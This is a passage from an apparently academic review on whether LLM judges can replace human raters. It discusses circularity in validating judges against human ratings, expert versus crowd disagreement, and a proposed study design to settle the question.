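Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on many datasets is hard to reconcile with the software studies, where it did not consistently improve on older judges. However, the studies used different tasks and standards. He and colleagues compared judges with people without allowing for a small loss, whereas the AltRA-Test allows one.

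### Whether validation on human ratings is circular

All of these tests use human ratings as the standard, so a judge that copies the raters' mistakes can pass. If careless raters accept Version A because it looks like the original, a judge that rightly rejects it will appear inaccurate and may fail.

People and models share some faults. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that both prefer answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% in a widely used set of human votes on chatbot answers. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing the content.

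The result also depends on which people provide the ratings. Narayanan compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. On whether a summary was consistent with its article, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 with those of five crowd workers. The crowd workers agreed well with each other, so both panels would have passed a check of inter-annotator agreement. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge's ratings did.

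The crowd's ratings hardly depended on which system had written a summary. That is a good reason to doubt the ratings, but it doesn't prove the experts right. Unlike Narayanan, Bavaresco and colleagues found that models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. They compared panels that had rated different texts, so Narayanan's comparison is cleaner, but it covers only one dataset.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three LLM judges agreed with each other far more (alpha 0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09) on how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. Each judge's scores correlated with the human average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the judges follow a pattern common to models rather than human judgement. That may be right, but the result casts as much doubt on the human ratings as on the judges, because agreement of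 0.09 makes the average of three people so noisy that even a perfect judge would probably correlate with it at only about 0.5.

The circularity objection is therefore strongest when the ratings come from a few hurried people, and much weaker when experts have marked each error and settled their differences. Even with better ratings, researchers have to assume that a validated judge will work on new material, which is the other half of the objection. Calderon and colleagues warn that some models' training data may have included popular test sets, so those models could agree less with people on new texts.

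People make mistakes on new material too, but even a mistaken reading is direct evidence of how at least one reader understands the text, as when a driver reads a new rule and concludes that reporting is optional. An LLM judge's score is evidence about readers only if its earlier agreement with them holds for the new material.

### What would settle the question

To settle whether a language model can replace the human judge, a study would need a standard independent of both the model and ordinary raters. Experts could mark every change of meaning in a set of new rewrites, and other readers could answer questions about what the text requires them to do. The set should include pairs of harmful and harmless edits, and the model judge should come from a different model family than the one that wrote the rewrites. Chen and colleagues already used separate model families to make, check and judge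 the edits.

The rubric needs as much care as the choice of model. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), a judge counted AI agents' reports of their teammates' mistakes as the agents' own false claims, and three capable models made the same error with the same rubric.

When the model and a human rater disagree, experts could decide which verdict is correct without knowing which one came from the model. This would show whether the model is more accurate than the rater, which a correlation with the average rating can't show. The experts should also check a sample of the texts on which the model and the rater agree, to find mistakes that both made.
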